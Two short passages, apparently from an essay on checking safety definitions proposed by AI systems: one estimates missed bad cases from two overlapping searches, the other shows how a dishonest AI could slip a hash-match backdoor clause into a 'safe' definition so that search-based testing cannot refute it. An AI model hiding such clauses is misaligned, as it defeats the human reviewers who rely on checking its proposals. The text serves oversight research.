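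Two independent searches would give a rough estimate of how many bad cases both have missed. Suppose one finds 20 bad cases and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second search found half of the first search's cases, so it probably finds about half of all bad cases, which suggests a total of 30. The two lists contain 25 different cases, so about five are still missing. But this estimate assumes that the searches don't tend to miss the same cases. If there were another hundred cases that neither could find, the lists would be the same. This is a serious worry when both systems learned from similar data.

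A dishonest system could make its definition almost impossible to refute by searching. It could choose a dangerous object x₀, compute its fingerprint k with a standard hash function h, and propose

Safe\*(x) :⇔ x meets every sensible requirement, or h(x) = k.

The dangerous object satisfies this definition. If the fingerprint has 256 bits, another system trying objects one by one would need around 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find a match. But a person reading the definition would notice the last clause immediately, unless it appeared in the middle of forty pages.
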